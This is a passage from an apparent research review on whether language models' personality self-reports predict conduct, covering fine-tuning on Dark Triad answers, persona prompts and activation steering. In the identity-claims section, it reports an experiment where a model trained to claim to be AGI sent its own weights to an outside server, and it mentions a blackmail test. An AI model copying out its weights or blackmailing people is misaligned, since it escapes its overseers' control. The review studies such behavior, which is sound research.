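The control rules out the explanation that any training on self-description damages a model, but it can't show whether the self-descriptive content caused the misalignment. Tagade and colleagues mention subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from output with no visible connection to them. A better control would train a fresh copy on the misaligned model's answers about something unrelated, such as summaries of news articles. If that copy also became misaligned, the self-reports would have passed on the trait regardless of their content. The finding also rests on one model and one source of misalignment. Weckauff and colleagues found that training models to claim consciousness raised self-assessed misalignment with almost no increase in harm.

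The team's experiments on self-recognition show how much the choice of control matters. The team trained misaligned models to pick out their own summaries from another model's. An early account of the work, *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, reported that this reversed misalignment, while a task in the same format, picking the longer summary, had little effect. It concluded that the self-related part of the task was crucial. The later paper added comparisons in which self-recognition training and training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions all brought GPT-4.1's average misalignment down to between 0.05 and 0.08. But when the training came before the misaligning data, self-recognition was the only one of these tasks to lower all four measures.

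### Identity claims and actions with tools

Rivera and Africa (2026) ran an experiment with real tools in *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*. They fine-tuned models on 600 answers in which the model claims to be artificial general intelligence (AGI) and compared them with models trained on 600 answers that deny it. They checked that the answers never mentioned shutdown, oversight or copying model weights. An auditor model then tried to draw out bad conduct over many turns, and a judge model scored the transcripts.

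On a composite score of concerning behavior, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.35 after being trained to claim to be AGI and 3.90 after being trained to deny it. In one scenario, the model trained to claim it sent its own weights to an outside server in both runs, while the control and the original model did not. Two open models did not show the same gap in scores. Their differences were +0.25 and −0.10, within the margin of error.

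Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a change in self-description followed by a change in conduct. The evidence is thin, with one training run per condition and 20 transcripts per model. The control was also not neutral. In a separate blackmail test, the GPT-4.1 trained to deny being AGI behaved better than the original, so the denial training may have improved conduct in addition to the claim training worsening it. A commenter on the post suggested that training a model to claim to be AGI teaches it lying and arrogance, since it learns to make a grand claim that it has reason to think false. The experiment also doesn't test any trait score, because a claim to be AGI is about what kind of system the model is.

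### Opposite answers, similar conduct

If training on test answers changes a model's conduct because of the trait the answers describe, training on the opposite answers should have the opposite effect. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained Qwen3-8B to reject 66 undesirable self-descriptions, such as "I insult people", taken from public questionnaires on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability.

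They used latent adversarial training, which makes the trained answer hard to dislodge. For a statement $x$ with the desired answer $y$, the method solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L_\theta\big(f(x)+\delta,\,y\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's internal activations and $L$ is the error on the desired answer. An inner search looks for the small disturbance $\delta$ that pushes the model hardest toward agreeing, and training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model disagrees anyway.

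The study measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, including requests disguised by five jailbreak methods. Compliance fell to nearly zero, although the training data contained no harmful requests. Part of the drop came from the model becoming more reluctant in general. It refused 66% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, up from 53%, but that increase is too small to explain the whole effect. For comparison, the team also ran conventional adversarial training on harmful prompts, which produced a model that refused 99% of the same harmless questions.

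Other models the researchers trained give reason to doubt that this is transfer from trait answers to conduct. They trained one on inverted answers, so that it agreed with "I insult people" and disagreed with "I love to help others", and others on shuffled answers or on traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. All of these models could also reach a compliance rate of 5% or less. If a model's answers and conduct reflect the same disposition, learning to call itself insulting should make it more willing to help with harm, but the model trained on inverted answers became less willing.

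The models differed in general ability. At the 5% level, the model trained to reject bad descriptions scored at least 19% higher than any variant on a general-knowledge test. The inverted model may have refused harmful requests partly because it had become worse at answering anything. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that relevant traits and consistent answers both matter for keeping the model useful. But a model trained on a mix of good and bad descriptions of the same traits, all answered in the desired direction, also lost ability. The advantage may come more from practice in disagreeing with bad statements than from the traits. The researchers offer a version of this idea as an interpretation that still needs to be tested.

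This is puzzling because training on dark answers made models endorse more harm in the Dark Triad results. The training methods and the measures both differ, however. A damaged model can still choose a harmful option, which takes one character of output, but it may be unable to comply with a harmful request, which takes a long, competent answer. Giving harmful requests to both the light and the dark models from the Dark Triad work, and scoring their full replies, would help to settle the matter.

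### A shared cause or a learned character

Suppose that better-controlled experiments confirm the transfer from answers to conduct. There are two quite different ways to understand it.

On one account, the original model has something like a disposition that already influences both its answers and its conduct. Fine-tuning on the answers changes this disposition because that is an efficient way to change the answers, so the model's conduct changes too. The small training sets fit this account well, since thirty-six examples seem too few to teach a model new habits in moral dilemmas but might be enough to shift a disposition it already has.

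The other explanation is that the model learns which character gives such answers. Its original training text describes many people who boast, scheme and despise others, and how they behave. When it is trained on 36 answers that only a schemer would give, the model imitates a schemer, and it lies because a schemer in a novel would. This explains equally well why small training sets are enough, because the model had already learned the character from its original training text. It also explains why the three traits moved together, since fictional villains tend to have all three.

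Tagade and colleagues have evidence against a simple version of this second account. They asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times and found that most gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. They argue that the training breaks up the model's usual character without installing a consistent new one. Training models on random answers to the self-recognition question made emergent misalignment worse in two open models, even though random answers describe no character. But the Dark Triad models could differ, since their training answers were highly consistent.

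The accounts make different predictions about answers attributed to someone else. A researcher could train one copy of a model to give the dark answers as its own, and another to give the same answers as those of a named stranger. If knowing the character were enough to cause bad behavior, the second copy should also behave badly when asked to act as the stranger, and normally otherwise. The shared-cause account gives no reason to expect training on the stranger's questionnaire answers to produce the stranger's conduct. Another option is to steer Dark Triad features inside a model, which doesn't require training it on any answers.

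### Why transfer does not validate the original score

These experiments may seem to show that a test is valid. If fine-tuning on its answers also changes conduct, the argument goes, the answers and conduct must depend on some of the same weights, so the disposition must have affected the score all along ($a$ cannot be zero).

The argument fails because shared weights do not imply a shared disposition. Almost everything a language model does depends on many of the same weights, so changing them for one purpose can have side effects on other behavior. Merzouk's inverted answers are probably an example, with conduct changing by a direct path ($e$ in the linear model).

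Training may also create the link between score and conduct that it seems to reveal. An untrained assistant might answer a Dark Triad questionnaire from its knowledge of how an AI assistant should describe itself, regardless of how it acts, so its $a$ would be zero. Fine-tuning on first-person answers could then teach it that the speaker in the questionnaire and the agent in the dilemmas are the same character. The score would then follow conduct, but only in the trained model.

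Even if $a$ was above zero from the start, the original scores can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a model's score is its disposition plus the effect of an answering habit that its developer instilled. Model A has a disposition of 4 and has learned to deny bad traits, which lowers its score by 2. Model B has a disposition of 3 and no such habit. Fine-tuning on dark answers raises each model's disposition and score by 1, and also raises its rate of bad conduct. The experiment succeeds in both models, but their original scores were 2 for A and 3 for B, even though A had the stronger disposition.

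Lulla and colleagues speculate that the original models scored lowest on psychopathy because safety training had suppressed it without removing the structure behind it. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared untrained models' questionnaire answers with how likely they were to generate particular replies to realistic user queries, and concluded that the questionnaires misrepresent how the models behave.

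Researchers would learn more from training copies of the same model in both directions than in only one. They would train one copy to give the dark answers and then record its conduct. They would train another on examples of dark conduct that never describe that conduct, and then give it the questionnaire. If answers and conduct were linked only because the first copy's training had created the link, the second copy's score should not change.

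## Persona system prompts

A persona system prompt takes only a sentence or two and works on models whose weights are secret, whereas training a model on test answers requires a dataset, computing time and permission to change the weights. Researchers can therefore test one model under hundreds of personas, which is more separate interventions than most fine-tuning studies can run.

A persona prompt works because a language model generates each word from all the text before it. In its training text, authors often describe a character and then show that character in action, so a description at the start of a conversation makes continuations that fit it more likely. Persona prompts are the least conclusive of the three kinds of intervention because the description is still in the model's input when it takes the test. A model described in its prompt as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate"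 can rate itself as kind just by matching words. A rise in the self-report is therefore almost guaranteed, and the result depends on whether behavior changes too.

### Questionnaires and generated text

The best-known early evidence is favorable. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues prompted models to show different levels of the Big Five traits. The models took personality questionnaires and wrote social media posts, which the researchers scored with a tool that estimates personality from language. In all four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2-Chat 70B, the questionnaire scores correlated strongly with the scores for the posts.

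*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports a similar result for open-ended answers to short scenarios. Two other language models graded the answers from 1 to 5. Prompts that described a trait raised every average score to nearly 5, and reversed descriptions turned the positive traits negative.

The questionnaire answers and the social media posts change together, but writing posts is close to self-description. People use them to present themselves, so a model playing an extravert can write about parties for the same reason it agrees that it likes company. To learn whether a persona changes more than self-presentation, researchers need a task in which the character doesn't talk about itself.

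### Two personas and two tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used tasks of this kind in *The Personality Illusion* and tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They used two personas, an agreeable one and one high in self-regulation, which had keywords such as "disciplined", "persistent" and "focused".

The researchers took three prompting strategies from earlier work. The first begins "You are a character who is" and lists the keywords. The second is an instruction to respond in a way that matches a first-person description, such as "I'm agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The third is an instruction to adopt the keywords as an identity and answer strictly according to it. For comparison, the researchers also ran the models with an ordinary system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or with no system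 prompt.

For each strategy, Han and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts from the model's scores whether the persona was present:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{1-P(\text{persona})}=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k z_k+\text{controls}.$$

Here $z_k$ is a standardized score, and the controls include the model and the sampling temperature. A score that is one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was present by $e^{\beta_k}$. The ranges below cover the three strategies.

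| Persona | Score | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy task | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.38 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking task | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

The self-reports separate the conditions clearly and the tasks hardly do. Sycophancy reached significance under some strategies but not others, and risk-taking under none.

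These coefficients measure how well a score separates the conditions, not how far the persona moved it. A small shift that occurred in every run would produce a very large coefficient. The questionnaire regressions also include six trait scores at once, while each behavioral regression includes only one. Average shifts in standard deviations would have been easier to compare, but the gap is probably too wide for the choice of statistic to explain.

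Conscientiousness scores, rather than self-regulation scores, best identified the self-regulation persona, with coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8. Words in the prompt like "disciplined" and "organized" usually describe conscientiousness, so the models may have been matching them to the items with the most similar wording.

### Whether the tasks are fair criteria

The tasks may have missed a real change in behavior, and both give some reason to suspect this.

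In the sycophancy task, the model gives a yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma. It then sees the dilemma again with a user's opinion that the opposite answer is more ethical, and the score is how often it switches. Han and colleagues expect an agreeable model to switch more, because agreeable people tend to seek harmony. But some of the human studies they cite concern how people manage impressions in job interviews, which is a different behavior from changing one's mind about a moral question. The instructions also ask for the most ethical decision, and a compassionate character might keep an answer that protects someone. The persona could also have changed the model's first answers, which the score does not measure.

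The risk task is a version of the Columbia Card Task. The model reads a description of 32 face-down cards, including how many are good and bad and what each is worth, and then states how many it will turn over. The round ends at the first bad card. People with stronger self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, so the researchers expected the disciplined persona to turn over fewer cards.

But the prompt also sets the goal of maximizing total points, so there is a correct number of cards to turn over. Suppose there are 30 good cards that add 10 points each and two bad cards that subtract 100 each. Another card is worth turning only while the remaining good cards would add more in total than the bad cards would subtract. That requires more than 20 good cards to remain, so there is nothing to gain from turning over more than ten. A disciplined, goal-oriented player should choose a number close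 to ten, and a careless one might choose too many or too few. The persona could therefore improve the choices without lowering the average number chosen. The model also names its number in advance, so it doesn't see points accumulate as it plays, and the task requires little self-control.

Han and colleagues chose these two tasks because they had produced the most counterintuitive patterns in an earlier part of the study, which used ordinary prompts. In that part, only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people. The persona experiment therefore started with behaviors that already followed self-reports poorly. It shows that naming a trait can leave a seemingly related behavior almost unchanged, but two tasks can't show how common this is. The researchers also didn't try a disagreeable or an impulsive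 persona, which might have had more room to change the behavior.

### Asking about the behavior itself

The same group took up part of this objection the following year. Even in people, broad traits predict single behaviors weakly, with correlations rarely above about .20, so the gap might have come from the questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the Big Five Inventory with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behavior. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. The planned-behavior items name the exact behavior, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate about .47 with behavior.

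The team tested 11 models on four tasks. They kept the card and sycophancy tasks. In the honesty task, each model answered factual questions, rated its confidence, and rated it again on review. This tests whether a model's confidence is well judged, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would deceive anyone. In the implicit bias task, each model sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups, and the team scored how closely the sorting followed stereotypes.

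Each task had two questionnaires about contrasting policies, such as playing the card game cautiously or playing for gain. The model did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one without the earlier answers. The team first varied only technical settings and the ordinary system prompt, then repeated the work with personas. The table shows average correlations within models, using whichever score from the new questionnaire did best on each task, which slightly overstates the results.

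| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Card task | .22 | .12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

Within one conversation, specific questions worked much better than general ones. On the first three tasks, the best Big Five correlations were only .06 to .07. Of all 88 Big Five correlations, three were significant and only one of those had the predicted sign, which is no better than chance.

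The sycophancy result shows why the shared conversation matters. A questionnaire about deferring to others leaves text about deference in the model's input, where it acts much like a system prompt. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation between self-report and behavior disappeared. The self-reports were fairly stable between the two conditions, with a correlation of .59, but the behavior was not (−.02). They conclude that the questionnaire had primed the behavior. An auditor who gave both tests in one conversation would have mistaken the effect of priming for evidence that the self-report was valid.

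Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

The implicit bias correlations stayed strongly negative, meaning models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias sorted words more stereotypically. The researchers compare these models to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire, and argue that training must have shaped both the self-reports and the behavior.

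A simpler explanation may be the way they calculate the correlation. Before computing it, they adjust the sign of the behavior score to fit the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose a model always has a bias score of 0.5, and it agrees strongly with the unbiased policy and weakly with the intuitive one. If the adjustment reverses the sign for the unbiased policy, the strong agreement is paired with a behavior score of −0.5 and the weak agreement with 0.5. The correlation is −1 although the behavior never changed. This would fit the task's almost perfectly stable behavior scores, which correlated .98 between the two conditions. The result would then show that models endorse a policy they don't follow, but it wouldn't be evidence that self-report and behavior change together.

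The same concern applies to the honesty result, the most encouraging one in separate conversations. The researchers report that other analyses support their main findings, including one based on the difference between answers about the two policies. They say this analysis does not work cleanly for honesty, because the two honesty policies are not true opposites, and they call the honesty result provisional.

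### Why steadier self-reports did not help

Kocielnik and colleagues hoped that personas would give a model a stable identity across conversations. They used 30 character descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas, and chose them to vary in demographics, occupation and personality.

The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, and more varied across conditions in half of them. But they did not produce a positive correlation in separate conversations for any model that had lacked one. The correlation for honesty fell, and the one for sycophancy rose slightly but stayed close to zero.

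The sycophancy figures explain much of this. The self-reports were already fairly stable, but the behavior had changed between conversations, so making the self-reports even steadier could not restore the link between the two.

For self-reports to predict behavior across personas, the personas have to change the behavior as well as the self-reports. General character descriptions give a model little basis for changing its behavior. A model may report different attitudes to risk as an accountant than as a sailor, but neither description specifies how many cards to turn over in a risk-taking task.

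The analysis also combines differences between personas with differences between the two policies. A test closer to intervention covariance would check, within each policy, whether the personas that report more caution also turn over fewer cards.

### Hundreds of police officers

The police study by Yost and colleagues comes closer to that design, but it uses scenario answers instead of self-reports. They wrote detailed personas for synthetic officers, based on types such as the tough cop, the nice cop and the lazy officer. For 500 of these personas, they compared scenario scores with results on EmoBench and TruthfulQA. Each persona is a separate intervention on the same model, so a correlation across personas is a standardized intervention covariance, though here it involves benchmark performance instead of conduct.

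| Scenario score | Correlation with EmoBench | Correlation with TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .70 | −.11 |
| Openness | .65 | −.36 |
| Honesty-humility | .36 | −.44 |
| Emotionality | .29 | .00 |
| Extraversion | .26 | −.79 |
| Conscientiousness | −.63 | .41 |

Agreeableness scores from a standard questionnaire correlated less strongly with EmoBench (.51) than scores from the scenario version did. However, the six scenario results are not independent, because each scenario offers one option per trait and a persona that picks one option more often must pick others less often. Personas chose the conscientious option 56% of the time on average, and those that chose it more often tended to score lower on agreeableness (a correlation of −.86). The large EmoBench correlations for agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness may therefore reflect a single contrast between warm and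 rule-bound answers.

The relationship in the honesty row is reversed, since personas that chose the honest and humble option more often did worse on TruthfulQA. Compared with the model without a persona, all eight officer types lowered the honesty-humility score and raised the TruthfulQA score, so the sign agreement is zero out of eight. The lazy officer produced the largest change in both. This doesn't prove that the scenario score is invalid, because TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which is a poor measure of honest conduct. But predicting TruthfulQA is weak support for a trait score when honesty-humility, the most relevant trait, predicts it in reverse.

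Yost and colleagues also fitted an item response model, which infers hidden trait levels from a pattern of answers. The probability that persona $p$ chooses option $k$ in scenario $j$ is

$$P(Y_{pj}=k)=\frac{\exp(\alpha_{jk}+a_j\theta_{pk})}{\sum_{k'}\exp(\alpha_{jk'}+a_j\theta_{pk'})}.$$

Here $\theta_{pk}$ is the persona's level of the trait that option $k$ represents, $\alpha_{jk}$ is the option's general appeal, and $a_j$ is how sharply the scenario separates personas. The team fitted this model to 250 personas and 150 scenarios. The estimated trait levels significantly predicted the matching choices for five of the six traits, but the team had estimated those levels from the same kind of choices, so this is a check of internal consistency. According to the abstract, latent trait scores predict the benchmarks, but the paper's reported correlations with the benchmarks use personas' ranks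 on the scenario scores.

Persona explained 3.8% of the variance in scenario answers, and scenario explained 38.9%. Yost and colleagues regard the persona figure as a lower bound because a persona may affect answers in some scenarios but not others, and their calculation counts this interaction as unexplained variance.

Scores on the self-report questionnaire and the scenarios also changed differently. Across 1,504 personas on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, their correlation was .50 for extraversion, between .22 and .34 for four other traits, and −.12 for honesty-humility.

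### Which behaviors follow a persona prompt

Some personas change consequential decisions. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a hospital department in which seven language model agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The reports on each case were identical in every run, and only the prompts for the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy changed.

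Each persona had two versions. One gave rules of conduct, such as ruling quickly and rejecting objections. The other described only traits and motives, and did not mention treatment, tests or the patient's family. An avoidant chair, for example, was anxious and thought first about who would be held responsible if things went wrong.

Without a persona, the chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs. With rules, an autocratic chair did so in 93% of runs and an avoidant one in 2%. Trait descriptions produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant effect, which implies rates of roughly 78% and 15%. Copying instructions can't fully explain these effects, because the trait descriptions never mentioned surgery.

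The trait descriptions reproduced quick decisions, delays and extra tests, but the chair still planned surgery in 88% to 100% of decisions. The descriptions also did not make the chair ignore warning signs, drop the backup plan or pass the decision to the family, although the psychological theories behind the personas predict all three. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may have prevented these behaviors. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with the scenario test TRAIT, where prompts had little success producing high psychopathy or low conscientiousness.

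Bai's study didn't give the chairs a questionnaire, so it can't show whether their self-reports would have moved with their decisions. It does help explain the failures in the card and sycophancy tasks. A fear of blame gives a character an obvious reason to postpone an operation, but being "disciplined" gives little guidance on the right number of cards, and being "agreeable" doesn't settle whether to reverse a moral judgment. In their steering study, Kocielnik and colleagues also report that trait descriptions in prompts move self-reports more than risk-taking, much as steering does.

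Persona prompts most reliably change the style of generated text and choices that the description directly concerns. Card choices, yielding to a user and confidence ratings have mostly not followed broad descriptions, and word associations barely change. Trait descriptions produce careless or harmful conduct less readily than the matching self-reports suggest. A score validated only with persona prompts may therefore be valid for how a model plays a character, but the model's conduct without that character remains untested.

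## Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's activations without adding a description to the conversation for the model to copy. If a questionnaire score and a behavior measure both move under steering, matching words in the prompt can't be the reason. But the direction the experimenter adds may encode more than the intended disposition, or something else instead, so it matters how the experimenter found it.

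### Three ways to find a direction

The most common method compares two sets of responses. The experimenter gets the model to respond in a way that shows the trait and in a way that shows its opposite, averages the activations at one layer over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. During later conversations, the experimenter adds the difference back in:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

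A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward the trait and a negative one pushes it away.

Persona vectors are directions of this kind. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, along with a largely automatic method for producing them. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to both ends of each Big Five trait. A language model reads a description of the trait and writes 40 questions whose answers should show it. The language model also writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the difference between its average activations under the two kinds.

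A persona vector captures how persona prompts changed the model's activations. Steering with the vector removes the prompts from the input, but if the prompts mainly made the model talk like a certain character, the vector may do the same.

Feng and colleagues tested the vectors on the remaining questions, with a judge model rating how strongly each answer expressed the trait from 0 to 100. At $\alpha=1$, the rating for being outgoing rose from 45 to 85, but the rating for being self-interested rose only from 8 to 13. It reached only 21 at $\alpha=2$, and they attribute this small increase to safety training. They also rewrote the items of the Big Five Inventory as scenarios and had a judge model score the steered model's free answers. For most traits, the scores rose almost in proportion to $\alpha$. Steering therefore changed the scenario answers, but the study has no separate record of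 conduct to compare them with.

The second method uses graded scores instead of two opposite groups. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Hermione Granger. They then recorded the model's activations while it answered ten general questions in character, and used linear regression to predict the trait scores from the activations:

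$$s_i=w^{\top}a_i+b+\varepsilon.$$

Here $s_i$ is a trait score, $a_i$ is the average activation over all characters with that score, and the weights $w$ are the steering direction. Each trait has ten items scored from 1 to 5, so there are at most 41 different scores to fit, while the activations have thousands of dimensions. Many directions would fit the scores equally well, and the one the regression produces might not affect behavior.

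The third method starts from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i w_i.$$

The number $f_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is, which is zero most of the time, and $w_i$ is the feature's direction. Experimenters can look for features that are more active in one set of responses than in another, or they can search the readable labels, which a language model usually writes after seeing text that activates the feature. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, steered with

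$$h'=h+\alpha\,\phi_i\,w_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the highest activation of the feature during the autoencoder's training. Setting $\alpha=1$ therefore adds as much of the feature as the autoencoder ever recorded.

A direction that distinguishes two kinds of text may not change a model's answers when added to its activations. One feature in Zhang's study was active in 88% of conscientious responses and only 10% of careless ones, but steering with it left the model's answers almost unchanged. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found practically no correlation (−.05) across 50 behaviors between how far apart the two sets of examples lay and how well steering worked. Researchers therefore have to test directions by steering with them, and they can end up keeping the ones that give the result they hoped for.

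### Strength and coherence

Steering must be strong enough to change the model's behavior but weak enough to keep its output usable. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the target behavior rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout as strength increased. Across their trials, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with around 80 and 88 for answers from models given a persona prompt.

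These averages combine very different behaviors, including talking like a pirate, writing in capital letters and impersonating Marie Curie. Personality traits were among the easier targets, with an average trait rating of 91, slightly above the 88 that prompting achieved on the same model. A steered model's trait score means little without the valid rate, because a reply can strongly express a trait and still fail to answer the question.

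### Personality features on TRAIT

To find features that respond to personality rather than to topic or phrasing, Zhang and colleagues generated 500 pairs of sentences for each Big Five trait. The two sentences in a pair describe the same situation and differ only in the reaction. For example, when a friend needs reassurance after a break-up, the agreeable speaker offers warm support and the disagreeable one focuses on practical realities. The researchers kept features that were active in at least 80 more sentences of one kind than of the other. Most of these still separated the pairs clearly after a language model reworded the sentences.

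They then steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with each candidate while it answered six questions about how it would behave, for example when someone needs help. A feature passed if a judge model, whose decisions psychologists checked, detected a clear shift between high-trait and low-trait behavior on at least one question, regardless of which sign of $\alpha$ produced which behavior. Finally, they selected one feature for each trait and gave the steered model TRAIT, a scenario test. The model had to reason in its own words before choosing an option, and its answer counted as valid if it was coherent and contained a choice that a program could extract.

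The comparison method was mean-difference steering, the first of the three methods above. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score for steering toward the trait, followed by the score for steering away from it. The score is the share of valid answers that were high-trait options.

| Trait | Score without steering | Feature steering: score | Feature steering: valid rate | Mean-difference steering: score | Mean-difference steering: valid rate |
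|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .705 | .785 / .628 | .942 / .994 | .807 / .422 | .993 / .987 |
| Conscientiousness | .870 | .904 / .829 | .961 / .985 | .715 / .763 | .930 / .800 |
| Extraversion | .446 | .661 / .397 | .985 / .972 | .295 / .143 | .924 / .862 |
| Neuroticism | .212 | .441 / .102 | .961 / .944 | .929 / .127 | .141 / .283 |
| Openness | .521 | .544 / .516 | .951 / .947 | .614 / .352 | .938 / .971 |

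With feature steering, all five scores moved in the expected directions and the valid rate stayed above 94%. Extraversion and neuroticism moved most, while openness differed by less than 3 percentage points between the two steering directions.

Mean-difference steering failed the test of opposite interventions on extraversion and conscientiousness, because both scores fell whichever way the researchers steered. On agreeableness and openness, however, it moved the scores further than the features did, with similar or better valid rates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to mean-difference steering because Zhang and colleagues took its strength from an earlier study of another model, and a lower strength might have worked better.

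The neuroticism result shows that a low valid rate can make a score misleading. Mean-difference steering seems to raise neuroticism from .212 to .929, the largest change in the table, but only 14.1% of the answers were valid. When asked whether to text an acquaintance to apologize, the steered model wrote more than 20 times that it felt stuck in this situation, which sounds neurotic but gives no advice.

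A simple calculation shows how much the missing answers matter. If a share $v$ of the answers is valid and a share $T$ of those is high-trait, then the share of high-trait answers had they all been valid lies somewhere between

$$vT\quad\text{and}\quad vT+(1-v).$$

Without steering, the range for neuroticism is .20 to .24. With feature steering it is .42 to .46, so the score rose no matter how the model would have answered the missing items. With mean-difference steering it is .13 to .99, so we can't tell whether the score rose or fell.

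The good results are less surprising given how the researchers chose the features. They tested a feature on TRAIT only after seeing it change what the model wrote about its own behavior in a described situation, and TRAIT items call for a similar response. In a check of 723 candidate features, psychologists accepted only 138. The study therefore shows that this model has features with the right effect, but not that changing a personality feature usually changes scenario scores to match.

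### Social skills in place of conduct

Zhang and colleagues used the same five features on SocialEval, a benchmark of interpersonal abilities such as teamwork and anger management. Some results resemble findings from personality research. Steering toward conscientiousness raised accuracy on responsibility management from .57 to .62, and steering away lowered it to .45. Steering toward extraversion raised expressive skill from .45 to .52 and lowered detail management from .50 to .41.

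The researchers treat these results as behavior, the third part of a framework from human psychology that relates persons, situations and behaviors. But an accuracy score measures what a model can do. A person may know how to calm an angry colleague and never do it. So SocialEval can show that a feature affects more than TRAIT answers, but a validity claim also needs a record of how the model actually behaves.

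The results also match human research less closely than they first appear to. Steering toward agreeableness left anger management and ethical competence unchanged and raised social warmth by less than one percentage point. The apparent benefits of agreeableness come from the drop in these abilities when steering away from it. Ethical competence fell from .63 in the introverted setting to .36 in the extraverted one, the largest drop in the extraversion results, but the researchers don't mention it when discussing extraversion. The tables list only selected abilities, which differ from trait to trait.

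Some of the tests seem to have very few questions. The three accuracies for artistic skill under extraversion steering match 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13, and those for organizational skill match 4, 6 and 7 out of 11. Four abilities also have identical accuracies, to four decimal places, under extraversion and neuroticism steering in both directions. Steering two different features is unlikely to produce identical results, so a copying error seems more probable.

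Openness is the most informative case because steering with the openness feature changed SocialEval scores but barely moved the TRAIT openness score. Going from negative to positive steering raised adaptability from .49 to .63 and lowered responsibility management from .64 to .51. The feature probably changes something other than openness. It is less likely that TRAIT measures openness badly, because a persona prompt in the same study moved the openness score to .62 and .40, which shows that the test can register a change.

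### Dark Triad features found in two ways

*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) bears most directly on joint movement. Lulla also led the work on fine-tuning models with Dark Triad questionnaires. In this study, Berg and Lulla steered Llama 3.3 70B without changing its weights, using sparse autoencoder features that they found in two ways.

For the first set, they gave the model 140 questionnaire statements and asked for its view of each in two or three sentences, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. Bare answers such as "strongly agree" had produced no useful contrast. They took the three features that best distinguished the manipulative answers, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For the second set, they searched the labels for words related to the traits and took features labeled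 "threats", "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts".

The model then took the Short Dark Triad questionnaire and rated 12 vignettes that Berg and Lulla wrote about situations such as taking credit for a team's work. Both measures run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are darker. For comparison, the researchers tested the model without steering, using a persona prompt that described a "deeply Machiavellian person".

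| Condition | Questionnaire | Vignettes | Change in questionnaire | Change in vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.56 | 1.38 | | |
| Contrast features, strength 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.60 | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| Contrast features, strength 0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | +0.75 | +0.77 |
| Contrast features, strength −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Label-search features, strength 0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
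| Machiavellian persona prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | +2.10 | +3.45 |

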